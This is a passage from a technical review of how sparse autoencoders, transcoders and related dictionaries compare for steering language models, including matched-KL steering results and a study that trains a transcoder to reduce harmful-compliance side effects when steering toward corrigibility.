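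The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation may overstate the link between interpretability and causal effects, because the concepts for the steering test came from descriptions based on what activates each feature. An SAE with accurate descriptions therefore has an advantage in both measurements.

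Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. Across the SAEs, the correlation between interpretability and percentage improvement was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. They take this to mean that interpretability stops mattering among the best steering features. But an SAE that steered badly at first has more room to improve, so the result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help. It could still predict how well the selected features steer.

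The correlation between interpretability and steering also depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 at 160 and at 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, so they are imprecise. The dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues scored had between 32 and 128 active features, near the sparse end of this range, where the correlation was strongest. Their scores therefore give some reason to expect transcoders to steer better, if the pattern among residual-stream SAEs also holds between SAEs and transcoders.

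## Which dictionary steers best when the size of the intervention is matched?

Kaneko and colleagues steered eight language models with eight kinds of dictionary, setting the strengths so that every dictionary changed a model's output by the same amount. The transcoder narrowly beat the plain SAE on every model. On Gemma-2-2B, it shifted the sentiment of the generated text by 0.167, against 0.161 for the SAE, on a scale where perfect steering in both directions would score 0.5. CLTs, crosscoders and end-to-end SAEs (which are trained to match the whole model's output) all beat both the transcoder and the plain SAE. No other published study seems to have steered with transcoders and SAEs at matched strength, so the comparison depends heavily on what this study held equal and what it counted as a transcoder.

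### Why equal coefficients aren't equal interventions

Adding $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream adds a vector of length $\alpha \lVert d_i \rVert$, so the same $\alpha$ gives the same length only if all decoder directions are equally long. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured these directions in two public collections of SAEs. The ones it used from Gemma Scope all had length 1, while those in Llama Scope ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. A coefficient of 10 therefore adds a vector of length 10 for any of those Gemma features, but the length is between 8.7 and 21.4 for a Llama feature. The paper warns that this difference can go unnoticed and interfere with attempts to reproduce a steering result.

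Rescaling every direction to length 1 removes only the difference in vector length. The scale of the residual stream also varies between models and layers, and adding a vector of length 10 is a much larger relative change to a stream of length 20 than to one of length 200. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) swept coefficients from −180 to 300 on Gemma-2-9B and warns that they can't be compared directly with the narrower range it used on a Llama model, because the SAEs normalise differently. Even at the same layer, two vectors of the same length can have very different effects, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

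Studies usually choose the intervention strength by its measured effect. *Information-Theoretic Design* limits the damage to the answer by considering only strengths that keep a rating of its format above a threshold, then compares each method's best score. Kaneko and colleagues instead fix how far the next-token distribution moves. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares interventions in two Gemma models under KL budgets, under a shared coefficient and under the strength that looks best in hindsight, and finds that the way strength is set changes how the interventions compare. It uses only residual-stream SAEs, but a comparison with transcoders would face the same problem.

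### What a fixed output KL holds equal

Let $p_{m,0}$ be the next-token distribution when the model runs through dictionary $m$ without steering, and $p_{m,\alpha}$ the distribution with steering at strength $\alpha$. Kaneko and colleagues measure

$$D_m(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{m,0}(\cdot \mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{m,\alpha}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

over a fixed set of contexts $c$. They try a range of strengths and interpolate to find the one at which $D_m$ reaches 0.05 nats per token (nats are the unit of KL with natural logarithms). They do this separately for each dictionary, task, random seed and direction of steering, on texts that they don't use for the final test.

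A small example gives a sense of the size of this budget. Suppose the next token is "good", "bad", "in" or "on", each with probability 0.25. One intervention raises "good" to 0.35, lowers "bad" to 0.15 and leaves the prepositions alone. Its KL is

$$0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.35} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.15} \approx 0.044 .$$

A second intervention raises "good" to 0.322 and lowers "bad" to 0.178, but it also raises "in" to 0.322 and lowers "on" to 0.178. Its KL is also 0.044. Half of that KL comes from changing the prepositions, so the intervention moves "good" by 0.072, compared with 0.10 for the first. At equal KL, a larger effect on the target leaves less room for changes elsewhere, so the score is a rough measure of narrowness.

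KL is quite a rough measure of an intervention's size because it doesn't distinguish swapping two harmless synonyms from swapping a right date for a wrong one. Kaneko and colleagues also calibrate on texts from the same task that they steer, so an intervention that ruined the model's arithmetic wouldn't raise the measured KL if it left the model's predictions on those texts unchanged. *STR: Supervised Transcoder Replacement for Reducing Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines a side effect as worse performance on some behaviour B after an attempt to improve behaviour A. Kaneko and colleagues don't test a behaviour B, and they acknowledge that equal KL doesn't guarantee equally specific changes in meaning.

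The budget also includes the intended change. *Strength Controls* used KL budgets that exclude the answer, which comes closer to measuring success at a fixed level of collateral change. Still, 0.05 nats is about seven times the largest average change in the three smaller models that Duan tested for stability and collateral effects, so these interventions are closer to practical steering.

### The eight dictionaries

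Kaneko and colleagues rebuilt all the dictionaries in one codebase and trained each on the same billion tokens of web text, with five random seeds. Each dictionary has 16 times as many features per layer as the stream has dimensions. Seven are baselines: a plain SAE, a TopK SAE, a transcoder, a CLT, a crosscoder, an end-to-end SAE, and a variant in which all layers share one encoder.

The eighth is their own method, sparse-to-sparse feature learning (S2S). Its aim is that the features active at one layer should predict which features will be active at the next. A dictionary at layer $\ell$ reads the stream and predicts the stream one layer later:

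$$z^\ell = \mathrm{TopK}(E^\ell r^\ell + b_e^\ell), \qquad \hat r^{\ell+1} = D^\ell z^\ell + b_d^\ell .$$

In the first phase of training, with 64 active features, the loss is the ordinary squared error $\lVert \hat r^{\ell+1} - r^{\ell+1} \rVert^2$. The second phase allows only 32 active features and changes the target. The next layer's encoder reads the prediction $\hat r^{\ell+1}$, and the loss compares the features it finds there with those it finds in the real stream:

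$$\hat z^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{TopK}(E^{\ell+1} \hat r^{\ell+1} + b_e^{\ell+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z^{\ell+1} - z^{\ell+1} \rVert^2 .$$

This second phase trains the last layer first, using the model's output distribution. It then freezes that layer and trains the one before it to predict the frozen layer's features, and so on down to the first. This is meant to pass information about what matters for the output back through the layers without running the whole model for every update. S2S took 12.3 hours to train on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 8.2 for the SAE and 50 for the end-to-end SAE.

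For steering, Kaneko and colleagues first measure each feature's average activation on two sets of text. For sentiment, these are the positive and negative sentences in SST-2, a collection of film reviews. For truthfulness, they are the correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers $v$, one per feature. During generation, the researchers add $\alpha v$ to the feature activations at every layer, decode the result and pass it on.

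The sentiment score is the average absolute change, when steering up and when steering down, in the probability of "positive" that a classifier assigns to 50 newly generated tokens. The truthfulness score is the improvement in picking the right answer from a list. Both changes are measured against the same dictionary's output with $\alpha = 0$, not against the original model.

### The scores

Each cell gives the sentiment shift followed by the truthfulness score, both at an intervention size of 0.05 nats per token. The table omits the shared-encoder variant, whose results are in its original paper. The TopK SAE is discussed below.

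| Model | SAE | Transcoder | CLT | Crosscoder | End-to-end SAE | S2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.124 / 0.203 | 0.131 / 0.234 | 0.146 / 0.284 | 0.149 / 0.293 | 0.155 / 0.312 | 0.167 / 0.347 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.139 / 0.274 | 0.148 / 0.302 | 0.160 / 0.362 | 0.167 / 0.382 | 0.171 / 0.403 | 0.186 / 0.458 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.146 / 0.293 | 0.155 / 0.332 | 0.170 / 0.391 | 0.178 / 0.412 | 0.174 / 0.432 | 0.197 / 0.498 |
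| Pythia-160M | 0.115 / 0.186 | 0.122 / 0.214 | 0.137 / 0.253 | 0.140 / 0.264 | 0.158 / 0.283 | 0.152 / 0.308 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.137 / 0.241 | 0.142 / 0.285 | 0.156 / 0.335 | 0.162 / 0.350 | 0.168 / 0.370 | 0.184 / 0.416 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.146 / 0.304 | 0.160 / 0.340 | 0.174 / 0.400 | 0.174 / 0.424 | 0.178 / 0.444 | 0.202 / 0.506 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.161 / 0.331 | 0.167 / 0.374 | 0.181 / 0.434 | 0.185 / 0.455 | 0.193 / 0.471 | 0.213 / 0.550 |
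| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.151 / 0.314 | 0.163 / 0.354 | 0.178 / 0.420 | 0.182 / 0.464 | 0.191 / 0.453 | 0.206 / 0.521 |

The transcoder steers better than the plain SAE in all 16 comparisons. Averaged over the models, its sentiment shift is 6% larger than the plain SAE's, while the CLT's is 16% larger and the end-to-end SAE's is 24% larger. Kaneko and colleagues tested their own method for statistical significance against each baseline but didn't test the baselines against each other. The transcoder's lead is probably real, since it holds across all eight models, but on Gemma it is only 0.6 of a percentage point in the classifier's probability, too small for a reader of the text to notice.

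S2S comes first in 15 of the 16 settings and is significantly better than every baseline in 12. The methods rank in the same order at budgets of 0.01 and 0.10 nats. Because Kaneko and colleagues invented S2S and chose the dictionary size and sparsity that suited it, one should discount its lead somewhat until another team repeats the result. This concern applies less to the transcoder and the SAE, because both are baselines.

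The truthfulness scores are harder to trust. If they are fractions, the 0.550 on Gemma is a gain of 55 percentage points in accuracy, which would be startling for so slight a change in output. The scores of 0.203 and 0.403 also can't be average gains in accuracy. The test has 163 questions and five seeds, so any such average is a multiple of 1/815, and no multiple rounds to either score. The scores may be on some other scale, such as relative improvement. Their order agrees well with the sentiment results, but the sentiment scores are a safer guide to the size of the gaps.

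### The sparsity rule may matter more than the target

The plain SAE follows an older design with ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Replacing that with TopK, and still training the SAE to reconstruct the stream, helps more than switching to a transcoder:

| Model | SAE | Transcoder | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.124 / 0.203 | 0.131 / 0.234 | 0.138 / 0.253 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.139 / 0.274 | 0.148 / 0.302 | 0.156 / 0.333 |
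| GPT-2 Large | 0.146 / 0.293 | 0.155 / 0.332 | 0.162 / 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.115 / 0.186 | 0.122 / 0.214 | 0.129 / 0.233 |

On these four models, changing the sparsity rule adds about 0.015 to the sentiment shift, and changing the target adds about 0.008. Pythia-1B shows the same pattern for sentiment, with 0.146 for the plain SAE, 0.160 for the transcoder and 0.166 for the TopK SAE. On GPT-2 Large, SAEs with two other sparsity rules scored close to the transcoder's 0.155, with 0.155 for JumpReLU and 0.158 for BatchTopK.

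The right comparison depends on the transcoder's sparsity rule, which Kaneko and colleagues don't specify. The transcoder steers better than the plain SAE, which is the right comparison if it uses ReLU, but worse than the TopK SAE, which is the right comparison if it uses TopK.

One control run used only the first phase of S2S training, which produces a TopK transcoder at every layer except the last. On GPT-2 Large it scored 0.155, again the same as the transcoder baseline and below the TopK SAE, which suggests that TopK doesn't improve the transcoder. But this control had 64 active features, and more active features seem to hurt, since S2S fell from 0.197 to 0.171 when its second phase also used 64 instead of 32. A TopK transcoder with 32 active features might therefore beat the TopK SAE. The 0.026 drop in S2S's score is also nearly three times the transcoder's lead over the plain SAE on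 GPT-2 Large, so even a modest mismatch in sparsity could produce the whole lead or hide a larger one.

In the tiny network whose MLP writes known directions, Korznikov and colleagues found that the transcoder did better than the SAE under every sparsity rule they tried, so the choice of rule can't explain every advantage transcoders have shown. However, their transcoder imitated an MLP.

### A transcoder for a whole layer

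The transcoder in the steering comparison seems to imitate something larger. Kaneko and colleagues cite Dunefsky and colleagues, whose transcoders predict an MLP's output. But in describing their tests, they explain that "transcoder-style methods" read the stream entering a layer and predict the stream that leaves it. In the notation used so far, the target is not $m^\ell$ but

$$r^{\ell+1} = r^\ell + \mathrm{attention}^\ell + m^\ell .$$

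The baseline's target contains everything the earlier layers wrote, along with the output of attention. The main reason to expect narrower effects from a transcoder is that its target leaves out what other components write, which isn't true here. The baseline is better described as a residual-stream dictionary that takes its input one layer too early. It is also at a disadvantage because its input is a single token position, so it has to predict what attention will bring from the others.

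The ablation results fit this reading. Kaneko and colleagues removed the most active features at one layer at a time and measured how much further the output moved from the original. On Gemma-2-2B the average increase in KL was 0.100 for the plain SAE and 0.142 for the transcoder. An MLP transcoder's features hold only what one MLP has just written, so one would expect removing them to do less than removing SAE features. (The larger effect says nothing in favour of cleanness, since a feature that disturbs everything would score well.)

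It's also unclear how such a transcoder steers at all layers at once. If a network that sees one token at a time replaced every layer's output in turn, attention would never run, and the model couldn't use earlier words. The damage Kaneko and colleagues report is far too mild for that, and they say their figures don't describe a recursive chain of transcoders. But they don't explain how the output of attention gets back into the residual stream.

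Their CLT does predict MLP outputs, at the layer its features read from and all later layers, which makes it the closest thing in the study to the transcoders used in circuit research. Its sentiment shift is larger than the plain SAE's on all eight models and larger than the TopK SAE's on the five models where the two are compared above (0.170 against 0.162 on GPT-2 Large and 0.174 against 0.166 on Pythia-1B, for example). This is the best steering evidence so far for dictionaries that learn from MLP outputs. It is not a clean test of the training target, because the CLT has many more decoder weights and took 34.4 hours to train on Gemma, about four times as long as the SAE. Features that write to several layers can also count twice when the experimenter edits every layer. Matching the KL corrects for this in the edit's overall strength, but not in how the edit is distributed across layers.

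### Steering with thousands of features at once

The list $v$ has an entry for every feature, of which there are about 37,000 per layer in Gemma-2-2B. Nobody in this experiment turned up a single feature and watched what it did. What the edit adds to the stream also turns out to depend surprisingly little on the features. Because the decoder is linear and its constant cancels,

$$D v = D\bar z^{+} - D\bar z^{-} = \overline{\hat r}^{\,+} - \overline{\hat r}^{\,-} ,$$

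where the bars are averages over the positive and the negative texts. The added vector is the average reconstruction of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones. If a dictionary reconstructed the stream perfectly, this would be the plain difference between the two average activations, which is the DiffMean method from AxBench. Every perfect dictionary would then steer in the same direction, whether its individual features were clean or hopelessly mixed.

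The dictionaries differ in the table, then, because each reconstructs imperfectly in its own way and the rest of the model runs on those reconstructions. A sparse dictionary might discard noise and keep the part of the difference that matters, which would be an advantage. But DiffMean itself isn't one of the baselines, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any dictionary improves on using no dictionary.

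Kaneko and colleagues report one measurement of individual features. For each feature, they take the absolute values of the fixed products $e_j \cdot d_i$ with all the features of the next layer and compute the share of the total that comes from the five largest. On GPT-2 Large, the average share is 23% for the plain SAE, 27% for the TopK SAE, 30% for the transcoder and 55% for S2S. More concentrated connections should make a feature's direct effects easier to forecast and perhaps narrower.

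The comparison slightly favours the transcoder, though. Its decoder writes to the same place that the next encoder reads, while a whole layer of the model lies between one SAE and the next. The products ignore that layer, and they also ignore which features are active. In another control, Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct map from one layer's features to the next layer's and got a share of 77%, yet the map predicted the next layer's activity slightly less well than passing the stream on unchanged did. They conclude that concentrated weights are easy to obtain and are not sufficient evidence of a real correspondence.

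### The damage before any steering

At every layer, the edit replaces the stream with a reconstruction and loses whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Kaneko and colleagues measured the effect of this replacement on GPT-2 Large with $\alpha = 0$ for three dictionaries. The control in the middle row went through both training phases but kept predicting the stream itself. LAMBADA tests how well a model guesses the last word of a passage.

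| Dictionary at every layer, no steering | Output KL from the original | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.137 | +11.8% | −4.3 points |
| Control for S2S | 0.101 | +8.4% | −2.9 points |
| S2S | 0.083 | +6.8% | −2.2 points |

The transcoder changes the output by 0.137 nats before steering starts, nearly three times the 0.05 that steering is then allowed to add. Using this method in practice would produce both changes, but the comparison includes only the second.

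Kaneko and colleagues argue that measuring gains from each dictionary's own unsteered output separates steering from reconstruction. That holds only if reconstruction damage doesn't affect how well the model responds to steering, and there are signs that it might. When they replaced the stream at one layer at a time on Gemma-2-2B, the average output KL was 0.083 for the plain SAE, 0.070 for the transcoder, 0.062 for the CLT, 0.057 for the crosscoder, 0.046 for the end-to-end SAE and 0.041 for S2S. The dictionaries' sentiment scores follow the same order, from worst to best. A less damaged model may respond better to steering. But on the GPT-2 models the TopK SAE did slightly more damage than the transcoder and still steered better, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

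Gains measured from different starting points can be very misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses results by Li and colleagues, who amplified a group of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B under four prompts. The gains in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, ranged from 2.96 to 37.19 points.

| Prompt | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
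|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| T2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
| T3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| T4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

The prompt with the largest gain has the worst final score. If one dictionary's reconstruction lowers a model's TruthfulQA accuracy before steering, part of the later gain may be recovery of that loss. Kaneko and colleagues don't report the accuracies at $\alpha = 0$ that would show whether this happened.

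An experimenter can avoid the problem by adding decoder directions to the original stream, so that every dictionary starts from the same unmodified model. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) does this with SAE features for this reason, and keeps the feature whose direction performs best.

Low damage doesn't prove that features are good either. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the remaining error. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than one that used transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLPs' outputs much less accurately. Evidently, a dictionary can capture detail that the model's predictions don't depend on. A fair steering comparison ought also to include ordinary neurons as a baseline, which this one lacks.

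### Matched dictionaries that nobody has steered with

There appears to be no comparison of skip transcoders with SAEs at matched output KL. Several teams have trained SAEs and transcoders under nearly identical conditions, but they did not compare steering. *DifFRACT* varied only the training objective and compared reconstruction at equal sparsity. Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the same MLPs with the same loss and compared how easy their features were to explain. *STR* steers through a transcoder that replaces a single MLP and leaves attention and all other layers unchanged, but it trains that transcoder to preserve behaviour during steering, so its results don't apply to ordinary transcoders.

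The materials for a matched comparison are freely available. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at three places in every layer, including the MLP's output, and transcoders for every layer, both with and without a skip path. All use JumpReLU and have decoder directions of length 1 during training. At four depths in each model, the SAEs and transcoders come in the same three widths (about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 features) and at the same three sparsity levels (10, 50 and 150 active features). The two smallest models also have CLTs.

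An experiment could remove most of the confounds in the existing comparison by using an SAE on an MLP's output, a transcoder and a skip transcoder for the same MLP, all with 64,000 features, 50 active and the same sparsity rule. The experimenter would add single decoder directions to that MLP's output in the original model, with strengths set to give equal output KL. The remaining differences would come from the directions themselves, and tests of unrelated abilities could show what else had changed. Including a residual-stream SAE from the same layer would show how much the results depend on where a dictionary is trained.

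No published steering comparison seems to have used the collection in this way. Google DeepMind presents the transcoders as tools for tracing multi-step computations, which may be why people have mostly thought of them as aids to circuit analysis. McDougall and colleagues trained extra random seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity, so an experimenter could check whether a gap as small as 0.006 would persist after retraining only for that combination.

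## Does training on downstream effects reduce side effects?

Side effects arise in the layers after an intervention, but the losses of ordinary SAEs and transcoders don't measure what happens there. End-to-end SAEs, which train on the model's final output, steered better than both transcoders and plain SAEs at matched output KL in Kaneko and colleagues' comparison. Supervised Transcoder Replacement steers a transcoder during its training, so that the loss includes the side effects.

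### Matching the model's output

Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs because a feature can matter a lot for reconstructing a vector and hardly at all for the model's predictions. An ordinary SAE may then spend much of its capacity on distinctions that no later layer uses. The second version of their method adds a penalty for departures from the original stream at every later layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell} \sum_{k > \ell} \lVert \hat r^k - r^k \rVert^2 ,$$

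where $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat r^k$ is the stream at layer $k$ with the SAE in place, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
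| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. The first version learned quite different features when trained with different random seeds, which implies that many sets of directions can produce nearly the same output. The second version's features were about as stable across seeds as an ordinary SAE's.

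Later layers can respond differently even when errors in the residual stream are small. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to make a base model imitate a version trained for reasoning. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the adapted model's hidden states still stayed close to the reasoning model's. But replacing only some of the reasoning model's layers with adapted ones gave a much higher output KL than it did with the bridging loss.

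Braun and colleagues didn't steer with their features, but it is mildly encouraging that the features' decoder directions were less crowded than those of an ordinary SAE. The average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower than in the ordinary SAE for the first version, and 0.04 lower for the second. Crowding was the best predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small, though not in Duan's other models, so end-to-end features might disturb fewer later features.

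The loss gives less reason to expect narrow effects than its name suggests, because it measures the output only when nobody has edited a feature. In the earlier example, two vectors $a$ and $b$, of length 1 and at right angles, always occur together. If $b$ doesn't affect later layers, an end-to-end SAE can drop it and use a feature along $a$, which has a sparsity penalty of 1, compared with 1.41 for a feature along $a + b$. If $b$ does affect the output, the SAE has to write both vectors, and one merged feature has a lower penalty (1.41) than two separate ones (2). The training therefore removes by-products that have little effect but can keep those that cause side effects. It may still reduce side effects under strong steering, since later layers that don't respond to $b$ at its normal size might respond to it at ten times that size.

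### Selectivity got worse

End-to-end SAEs did worse on some direct tests of whether features have narrow effects. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) compared SAEs trained on reconstruction error alone with SAEs trained throughout on a mixture of reconstruction error and output KL. Both raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts, but the end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing the others. They also did worse on two tests that ablate features, one to remove a misleading association from a classifier and the other to damage a classifier for one chosen concept.

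Karvonen suspects the order of the training data is to blame. An ordinary SAE can train on activations in random order, whereas an end-to-end SAE has to process whole passages, so each batch contains many related tokens. This explanation seems incomplete, because the ordinary SAEs in the comparison were apparently trained on the data in the same unshuffled order, and in a separate fine-tuning test, increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 changed the scores very little.

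Most of the improvement in output may not require new features. When Karvonen added output KL to the loss only for the last 25 million training tokens, the gap in prediction loss shrank by 20–50%, about as much as with full end-to-end training. A tiny, rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights gave over half of that benefit. Fine-tuning had inconsistent effects on selectivity. It raised the RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs and lowered those of TopK SAEs, but had the opposite effects on the test of misleading associations.

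These results don't contradict the steering scores, because RAVEL tests whether the model's other knowledge is preserved, and Kaneko and colleagues didn't. An end-to-end SAE could be better at shifting sentiment but worse at leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

Other work on downstream training has mostly measured the strength of effects. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, let an SAE choose its active features partly by the gradient of the model's output, which favours features with small activations and large effects. They found some evidence that the resulting features steer more effectively on average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, built a transcoder into a model's reasoning loop and trained it partly on the model's language-modelling loss. Removing a few of its most active features lowered accuracy on school maths problems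 by up to 16.5%, far more than similar removals did in models with dense reasoning steps. Those features clearly matter to the model, but this test doesn't distinguish features whose removal disrupts every kind of reasoning from features whose removal disrupts a single step.

### Training a transcoder while steering it

*STR*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, includes a side effect in the training loss. The target behaviour, A, is corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or modification. The protected behaviour, B, is the model's usual response to harmful requests, which is mostly to refuse.

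A transcoder replaces the MLP in one layer of a chat model, and the rest of the model stays frozen. The transcoder has 65,536 JumpReLU features in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and 131,072 TopK features, with 128 active, in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering is limited to 256 features, chosen before the supervised training because their activity best separates examples for and against the target behaviour.

During training, an auxiliary vector $u$ steers the chosen features, and the training adjusts $u$ along with the transcoder's weights. In the Gemma models,

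$$z'_i = \max(z_i + \alpha u_i,\, 0), \qquad \hat m = D z' + b_d ,$$

with all other features unchanged. The Llama version adds $\alpha u_i$ without the cut-off at zero. Let $K_D(s)$ be the average KL between the original model's next-token distribution without steering and the replacement's distribution under steering $s$, on dataset $D$. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log U}_{\text{target, steered}} \;+\; \underbrace{K_B(\alpha u)}_{\text{protected, steered}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac13\big[K_A(0) + K_B(0) + K_G(0)\big]}_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

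Here $U$ is the probability that the steered model assigns to the corrigible answer out of two, and its logarithm is averaged over examples. The second part trains the steered model to answer harmful requests as the original model would without steering. The third trains the model to behave like the original when steering is off, including on general instructions, $G$.

No part of this loss compares $\hat m$ with the output of the MLP that it replaces. The network has a transcoder's form, because it reads the MLP's input and writes its output through sparse features, but it has a different training objective. Form and objective can vary independently:

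| Dictionary | Form | What the loss compares | Steered during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | autoencoder | the reconstruction with the original vector | no |
| Ordinary transcoder | transcoder | its output with the MLP's output | no |
| End-to-end SAE | autoencoder | the model's outputs, and sometimes later activations | no |
| Supervised Transcoder Replacement | transcoder | the model's outputs | yes |

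After training, Yu and colleagues freeze the transcoder, set $u$ aside and use three existing methods to fit new steering vectors in the space of the 256 features. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference in activation between answers for and against the target. Supervised steering vectors (SSV) start from CAA's direction and tune it to raise $U$. OPIUM also starts from CAA's direction and tunes it to imitate CAA on target prompts, but it is the only one of the three with its own protective term, which aims to keep a later layer's activations on harmful requests unchanged.

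The baseline applies the same methods to the original model and adds a dense vector to the layer's output. Both sides of the comparison use vectors of the same nominal length at the same strength, $\alpha = 2$.

### Results for three models

The harmful training requests came from SALAD-Bench. The main test uses 1,073 requests from three other datasets (HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT), and a language model judges whether each answer fulfils the harmful intent. Target utility is the average of $U$ over 716 new questions, expressed as a percentage. Each cell gives the original model first and the replacement second.

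| Model | Steering | Target utility, original / replacement | Compliance with harmful requests, original / replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 77.11 / 78.50 | 11.44% / 10.85% |
| | CAA | 80.31 / 79.53 | 45.85% / 14.49% |
| | SSV | 79.74 / 79.57 | 42.46% / 14.42% |
| | OPIUM | 80.66 / 79.35 | 38.85% / 13.83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 76.71 / 79.25 | 17.16% / 16.29% |
| | CAA | 83.15 / 82.23 | 25.82% / 14.41% |
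| | SSV | 74.10 / 84.73 | 20.37% / 15.36% |
| | OPIUM | 80.75 / 80.18 | 17.41% / 16.54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 73.15 / 78.19 | 10.92% / 11.09% |
| | CAA | 81.46 / 84.13 | 32.77% / 12.29% |
| | SSV | 82.02 / 84.13 | 34.97% / 12.91% |
| | OPIUM | 81.35 / 84.09 | 26.33% / 12.36% |

With supervised steering vectors on Gemma-3-4B, compliance falls from 42.46% to 14.42%, close to the unsteered model's 11.44%, and utility stays almost the same. This serious side effect also falls on datasets that the training never used. On HarmBench, compliance is still higher with the replacement (29.72%) than in the unsteered model (25.42%).

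On Llama the fall is only five points, since steering had added little more than three to the original model. The ten-point gain in utility mostly reflects a bad baseline, because SSV made the original Llama less corrigible than it was without steering. Compared with CAA, the best method on the original Llama, the gain is 1.6 points. OPIUM is the only case without a clear safety benefit. Its compliance on Llama changed by −0.86 points (95% confidence interval −2.79 to +1.02).

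The replacement is also more corrigible than the original before any steering, so part of its utility isn't an effect of the intervention. Measuring SSV from each model's own unsteered score gives a different picture:

| Model | Change in utility from steering, original / replacement | Change in compliance from steering, original / replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +2.63 / +1.07 | +31.02 / +3.57 |
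| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.61 / +5.48 | +3.21 / −0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +8.87 / +5.94 | +24.05 / +1.82 |

In both Gemma models, steering affects the target less in the replacement than in the original, so some of the improvement in safety may come from a weaker intervention. Using edits of equal nominal length doesn't prevent this, because the cut-off at zero changes their actual size and later layers may respond less to them. A weaker intervention is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since in Gemma-3-12B the replacement keeps two-thirds of the original's effect on the target with less than a tenth of the harm. Steering the original model at several strengths would show how much of the improvement it explains.

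Models with similar average utility can also behave differently. With SSV on Gemma-3-4B, the replacement scored higher than the original on accepting changes that would make it less helpful, honest and harmless (65.23 against 61.31), and lower on accepting changes in the opposite direction (90.36 against 92.59).

Refusing harmful requests is also the only protected behaviour in the experiment. The tests don't cover harmless requests under steering, so a replacement that began refusing those too would still score well on safety. The corrigibility questions wouldn't reveal this, because they only compare the probabilities of two given answers.

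### Where the protection could come from

In the Llama version, steering with a fitted vector $v$ gives

$$D(z + \alpha v) + b_d = (D z + b_d) + \alpha D v .$$

The edit adds the same vector, $\alpha D v$, at every token, which is equivalent to the baseline's method of adding a vector to the layer's output. For a given text, steering doesn't change $z$, because the edit comes after the transcoder has computed it. The protection must therefore come from the direction $Dv$ or from the transcoder's output without steering.

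If the reduction in side effects comes from the steering direction, the training has produced a narrower way to steer. But the transcoder could instead learn to write a stronger refusal signal on harmful requests. Suppose the original model refuses with a log-odds of 3, or 95% of the time, and steering lowers the log-odds by 4. The model then refuses only 27% of the time. If the transcoder raises the log-odds to 6, the model refuses 99.8% of the time without steering, a change of less than five points that the unsteered part of the loss penalises only mildly. The same steering then leaves the log-odds at 2, and the model still refuses 88% of the time. The side effect shrinks in this example without any feature becoming narrower, and a dense MLP could learn to do the same.

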